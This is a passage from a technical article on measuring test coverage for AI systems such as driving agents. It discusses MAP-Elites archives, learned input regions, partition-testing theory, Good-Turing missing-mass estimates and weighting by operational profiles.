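The spacecraft results bear more directly on coverage, because the method that filled more cells did not find failures in more cells. The features were the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites filled 14% more cells than random testing, and Novelty Search filled up to 20% more. But MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, compared with 138% more for Novelty Search. The results for Novelty Search varied a lot between runs, so this difference is uncertain.

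Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far the final state of each failed landing was from its three nearest neighbours. These states were up to 30% closer together for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing. The researchers think this happened because the craft first touched down in many different ways but then often hit the same edge of the landscape. The archive counted these as different failures because its features described the first contact. A grid based on the end of the flight would have shown much less variety.

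### Regions learned from the data

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) uses an algorithm to divide up the inputs. It reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers and groups inputs with similar lists. It tries several ways of doing this, and each time trains a neural network to recognise which group an input belongs to. It then keeps the grouping in which the network is best at telling apart the hardest pair of groups. For handwritten digits, this produced a map of 90 regions.

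The researchers checked the regions against planted faults, using 388 mutants of networks for six tasks. They made the mutants by changing how the networks were trained, such as by using wrong labels or a different learning rate. Training involves chance, so they trained each network and each mutant 20 times. A set of inputs detected a mutant if the mutant performed clearly worse than the original network on those inputs.

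For each mutant, the researchers ranked the regions by the share of inputs that the mutant got wrong more often than the original did, then added regions in that order until the combined set detected the mutant. On average, the combined set held about 9% of the inputs. Random sets of the same size detected the mutant 65% of the time, but this comparison favors the chosen regions, which were guaranteed to detect it. A fairer experiment would choose regions using some mutants and test them on others.

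Some evidence suggests that the regions would pass such a test. On the digits, one region was among those chosen for 68% of the mutants. The chosen regions held only 2.5% of the images on average, so a typical region would appear far less often by chance. For photographs, the most frequently chosen region appeared for 27% of the mutants. Some parts of the input space therefore seem to be weak under many different faults, which supports dividing it up. However, the advantage over random sets was small on two tasks. Random sets detected the mutants 88% of the time for steering a car and 99% of the time for estimating where an eye is looking.

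De Vita and colleagues also compared their map of the digits with DeepHyperion's, using about the same number of cells for each digit. The similarity between the maps was 0.605, which they consider low; a score of 1 would mean that every region in one map fell inside a single region of the other. They then checked, for six networks, how well each map separated misclassified images from the rest. Their map did better for three networks and DeepHyperion's for the other three. This partly confirms the sceptics' prediction that a different grid would give a different picture of where a system is weak. It also suggests that the best grid depends on the network under test.

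### Who should choose the features

Learned regions save work and reduce the influence of the tester's preferences. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella also move towards automating the choice. But a learned region may be hard to interpret. De Vita and colleagues asked people to sort images into pairs of regions and compared their accuracy with the network's. For digits, people and the network tended to be less accurate on the same pairs (correlation 0.74). For photographs, the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant. In one example, three regions of horse pictures differed mainly in whether the background was dark, white or outdoors. A tester would struggle to explain why covering those three regions makes a system safer. Learned regions also can't represent a condition missing from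 the data.

Hazard analysis gives a better reason for including a feature. It is a systematic review of how a system could cause harm and under what conditions. For the driving agent, it might list low sun, worn lane markings and pedestrians hidden behind parked cars. Their link to harm does not depend on what the search finds. However, hazard analysis misses dangers that nobody thinks of, and it can produce far too many features for one grid. Twelve conditions with three levels each make 531,441 cells. Covering only pairs of conditions, the kind of shortcut that Dola and colleagues use, reduces this to 594 combinations but is less thorough.

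Whoever chooses the features should not also benefit from a high score. DeepHyperion's developers chose their own features, which is reasonable for research, but a contract that required 80% coverage would be a weak safeguard if the supplier did the same. An independent assessor could work with people who know the system's hazards to set the features, their ranges, the number of levels and the rule for storing tests before the search begins. Otherwise a supplier could turn 80% into 100% by merging two columns and two rows, as in the first table.

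The assessor can then check the features against failures that the search did not produce, such as those from random drives. Suppose 5% of random drives fail. If the failure rate is 20% in low sun and 1% otherwise, the grid needs a feature for low sun. If the failure rate is about 5% at every level of traffic, traffic adds little on its own, although it might matter in combination with another feature. A thousand drives would produce only about 50 failures, an average of two per cell on a grid of 25, so this check works better for one feature at a time than for the whole grid.

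## Whether one kept test per cell shows how many failures remain

The search found no failure in 14 of the 20 visited cells of the driving archive. This doesn't show that the agent is safe in those cells, because each includes countless other roads with cars in other positions.

Programmers face the same problem in *partition testing*, which divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few inputs from each. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared this method with choosing inputs at random in simulations, and found partition testing only slightly better for the same number of tests.

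### When one test per cell is enough

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class *homogeneous* if its inputs either all succeed or all fail. One test then shows whether the whole class succeeds or fails. A tester could get such classes by grouping inputs that have the same correct output and the same actual output. But a tester who could form these groups would already know where the two outputs differ and wouldn't need to test.

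*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models a program's inputs as a set of homogeneous regions of any number and size, without assuming that the tester knows which ones contain errors. Archive cells are much coarser than these regions. A single driving cell could contain many of them, including a small one where a lorry hides the lane markings.

If a system fails on a share $\theta$ of the situations it meets in use, $n$ tests drawn at random from use find at least one failure with probability

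$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n$$

If the tester instead draws $n_i$ tests at random from each cell $i$, and that cell has a failure rate of $\theta_i$, the probability is

$$P_{\text{cells}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Take 25 cells, 25 tests and an overall failure rate of 4%. Random testing finds a failure with probability $1-0.96^{25} = 0.64$, wherever the failures are. The result of running one test per cell depends heavily on where they are:

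| Where the failures are | One test per cell | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| One cell with 1/25 of use, which always fails | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Every cell, each failing 4% of the time | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One cell with 80% of use, which fails 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.64 |

In the last row, 24 of the 25 tests are in cells that contain no failures. Running 20 of the 25 tests in the busy cell instead raises the probability of finding at least one failure from 0.05 to $1-0.95^{20} = 0.64$.

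In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) found that dividing the inputs into classes and testing each one is never worse than random testing if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this in 1994 to classes of different sizes, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) report a later proof that only proportional allocation is never worse than random testing, whatever the program.

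The reason is a fact about averages. If cell $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of use and gets $n w_i$ tests, the probability that every test passes is

$$\Big[\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{w_i}\Big]^n$$

The bracket is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers with the same weights, which here is $1-\theta$, the pass rate for random tests. So the tests are at least as likely to find a failure as random ones.

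Proportional testing can require many tests when cells differ greatly in use. If the other 24 cells share the remaining 20% of use equally, giving each of them one test requires 120 tests, 96 of them in the busy cell. When fewer tests are available, Chen, Tse and Yu suggest a compromise in which every cell gets one test and each further test goes to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. With 50 tests, 26 would go to the busy cell, and the probability of finding its failures would be 0.74. Random testing would raise that probability to 0.87 but would probably miss about 16 of the other 24 cells.

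Hamlet and Taylor varied Duran and Ntafos's simulation in several ways, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In further simulations, making the classes more homogeneous mattered less than Hamlet and Taylor expected. Partition testing had a clear advantage when some classes had failure rates far above the average and the tester sampled those classes more heavily than ordinary use would.

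Some evidence suggests that failures of neural networks concentrate in this way. For the steering network, De Vita and colleagues found that the inputs revealing a planted fault often came from only a few of their learned regions, and sometimes from one. A grid that isolated such a region would match the case in the first row of the table, but isolating it depends on choosing the right features.

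Hamlet and Taylor are more pessimistic about tests that all pass. After $n$ independent random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$. They estimate that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 25 uses. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million successful tests.

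### Many tries behind one elite

Supporters can reply that MAP-Elites keeps the most severe test it finds in each cell, so an elite that the agent passed may be the most severe of a hundred attempts rather than a single random test. In the busy cell that fails 5% of the time, 100 independent tries would find a failure with probability 0.994, compared with 0.05 for one try. A search that moves towards more severe tests might need fewer tries.

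This is a good reply, but neither the finished archive nor its coverage figure includes the number of tries. That number makes a large difference, as these limits for a cell without failures show:

| Independent random tests in the cell, all passed | Failure rates above this are ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Reporting how many tests the search generated in each cell, alongside the elite it kept, would add a lot of information for almost no work. Zohdinasab and colleagues used the results of all the tests generated in each cell to flag regions where failure was likely. Testers could use the same log to find apparently safe cells that the search had barely tested. These cells are likely to be at the edge of the filled area, because small changes to stored tests tend to produce new tests near them.

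The limits in the table do not strictly apply to tests from MAP-Elites, because the tests are not independent. All hundred tries in one cell may be versions of the same road. If severity rises steadily towards a failure, the search will probably find that failure sooner than random testing would. But if the agent fails only when a lorry hides the lane markings, making a bend slightly sharper each time may never reveal the failure.

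A tester who wants valid limits on failure rates can run fresh random tests in the apparently safe cells after the search. Ruling out failure rates above 5% in each of the 14 cells takes 59 tests per cell, or 826 in all. But each of these 14 conclusions has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester needs 110 tests per cell, or 1,540 in all. Hamlet and Taylor use the phrase "divide and founder" for a similar difficulty in partition testing, where splitting one problem into many means that each part needs stronger evidence than the whole did. The tester needs still more tests if a test's cell can be learned only by running it, since many tests will fall in other cells.

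The elite's severity is also useful. After 300 tries, a worst result of 0.3 is more reassuring than one of 0.9, although the agent's behaviour could still change abruptly between two tests. Neither number is evidence about cells the search never reached.

### Failures in cells that no test has reached

Ecologists surveying a forest similarly want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' methods to *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and each kind of program behaviour to a species. For an archive, the species would be the cells.

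The central tool is the *Good-Turing estimate*. If $f_1$ is the number of cells that exactly one test has reached and $n$ is the number of tests, the probability that the next test reaches a new cell is about

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For example, 200 random drives might reach 20 cells, four of them only once. The estimate is then 4/200, or 2%, because four of the 200 drives reached a cell that none of the other 199 did. Each of those four would count as a discovery if we set it aside and compared it with the rest.

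The estimate needs a log of every test because the archive keeps only one test per filled cell. With 20 stored tests, the archive alone would give an estimated probability of 20/20, or certainty, that the next test will reach a new cell.

The tester can also count a pass and a failure in the same cell as two species, much as Böhme separates crashing inputs from others that take the same path through a program. The first failure in a visited cell would then also be a discovery. If six combinations of cell and result occurred once each in the 200 drives, the estimate would be 6/200, or 3%. This would be an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next drive reveals a failure in a cell, visited or empty, that has had none so far.

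Böhme illustrates the method with a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash and had found 4,944 paths through the program, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. Twelve hours later it had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. The time since the last new path would have been a much less reliable measure, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

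Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, including those not yet found. If $S$ is the number found and $f_2$ is the number found exactly twice, a common estimate for a large sample is

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

At 12 hours $f_2$ was 70, which gives an estimated total of 4,944 + 1,427 = 6,371 paths and a path coverage of 77.6%. The same calculation could be used to estimate how many cells of an archive the search could fill, which is the denominator that Mouret and Clune wanted.

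The later results are a reason for caution. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Judged by that total, coverage at 12 hours had been about 91%. The estimate after one day, about 5,200, was lower than the number the fuzzer eventually found. Böhme also limits the claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. In the driving example, a generator that never produces rain could have an estimated discovery probability near zero, but that estimate would not cover wet roads.

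The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high in fuzzing. An input usually runs many parts of a program, so one unusual input can produce many singletons, the elements that only one test has reached. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the *inputs* that reached at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. The two methods agree for an ordinary archive, where each test belongs to exactly one cell. The correction would matter for measures such as Dola and colleagues', where one test can cover ten pairs of features.

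### Why a search that learns biases the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the chance of reaching a given cell is the same for every test. MAP-Elites breaks this assumption because it makes new tests by altering stored ones. For example, the search may have almost no chance of producing a road with very sharp bends in dense traffic until it has stored one with very sharp bends in heavy traffic. After that, a small alteration to the stored road may be enough.

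Modern fuzzers similarly store inputs that reach new code and alter them. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error *adaptive bias* and note that it can make estimates too high or too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates were substantially too low. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

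Researchers have tried to correct the bias, with limited success so far. Lee and Böhme compared three corrected estimates with what fuzzers later discovered in eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program and typically about 2,600 times too low. Another was typically about 70 times too high. Their own version reduced that to about 33 times too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate but could waste a lot of testing.

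Another idea is to wait until the search has little left to learn. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a proposed signal that this has happened, which is that the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. They plan to compare adaptive fuzzers with random ones, and to use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) also proposes checking such estimates against programs with known answers.

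Even if the signal works, it would not mean the search had finished. If all cells were equally easy to reach, the two counts would become equal after an average of about two tests per cell, when around 13.5% ($e^{-2}$) of the cells would still be empty.

For an archive, the tester can more simply run a separate batch of random tests after the search, using a generator that does not change, and count how many land in cells the search left empty. If 12 of 1,000 do, those cells account for about 1.2% of that generator's output. This avoids adaptive bias because no new test affects the choice of another. Whether 1.2% is a lot depends on how closely the generator's tests resemble the roads where people will use the car.

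### How often each cell comes up in use

Archive coverage gives every cell the same weight, so it contains no information about how often users will meet the situations in it. An *operational profile* supplies this information by listing how often each situation occurs in use. If $w_c$ is the share of use in cell $c$, coverage weighted by use is

$$\sum_{c \in V} w_c$$

All five empty cells in the driving archive combine bends with heavy or dense traffic. Those conditions might account for 2% of driving on quiet country roads and 35% in an old city centre. With the same agent, tests and ordinary coverage of 80%, weighted coverage would then be 98% on the country roads and 65% in the city centre.

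A profile can also change which failures look most important. The archive's worst failure on sharp bends in heavy traffic has a severity of 1.3, compared with 1.1 on moderate bends in heavy traffic. Suppose the first cell accounts for 0.1% of drives and the agent fails in half of them, while the second accounts for 5% and the agent fails in 2% of those. The first cell then produces 5 failures in every 10,000 drives and the second produces 10. An archive of elites doesn't provide these failure rates, because the search selected each elite for being unusually bad. Estimating them requires random tests within each cell.

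If the tests are random samples of real use, the Good-Turing method directly estimates the share of use that falls in unvisited cells. Statisticians call this share the *missing mass* (*Rarity of Singletons Matters*, 2026). *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared in the data, but fewer times than a chosen minimum. This suits archives because a cell with one test is hardly better understood than an empty one.

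Suppose 1,000 recorded drives fall on a grid of 625 cells, with 40 cells reached once, 25 twice and 20 three times. About 40/1,000, or 4%, of future driving should fall in cells with no recorded drives. Good's method estimates the share of future driving in cells reached exactly $k$ times as $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$, which gives 5% for cells reached once and 6% for cells reached twice. In total, about 15% of future driving would fall in cells with fewer than three recorded drives. A finer grid would usually raise this figure because it spreads the same drives over more cells.

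*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a limit on the missing mass for deciding when to release an AI system. It argues that testers of AI systems should aim to cover what users will actually do, rather than cover inputs and outputs evenly as software testers usually try to. Its limit stays valid however often the tester checks it. With an ordinary 95% limit, someone who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The paper's limit is therefore a much better basis for a stopping rule than the percentage of filled cells. But it assumes independent samples from real use, and the tests that MAP-Elites generates don't meet that assumption.

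Reliable profiles are hard to obtain. Chen, Tse and Yu point out that nobody may know how people will use a new product, that use can change over time, and that users may behave very differently from one another. They also cite the objection in principle that software quality does not intuitively depend on normal usage. A tester can at least calculate weighted coverage under several plausible profiles. If it ranges from 65% to 98%, the result depends more on where people drive than on what the search did.

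Weighting by use can also hide rare disasters. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing, but they call it the only way to deal with catastrophic failures that may be too infrequent to appear before release. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car in one drive out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 random drives for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A grid with a cell for hidden pedestrians gives that situation the same weight as an empty straight road.
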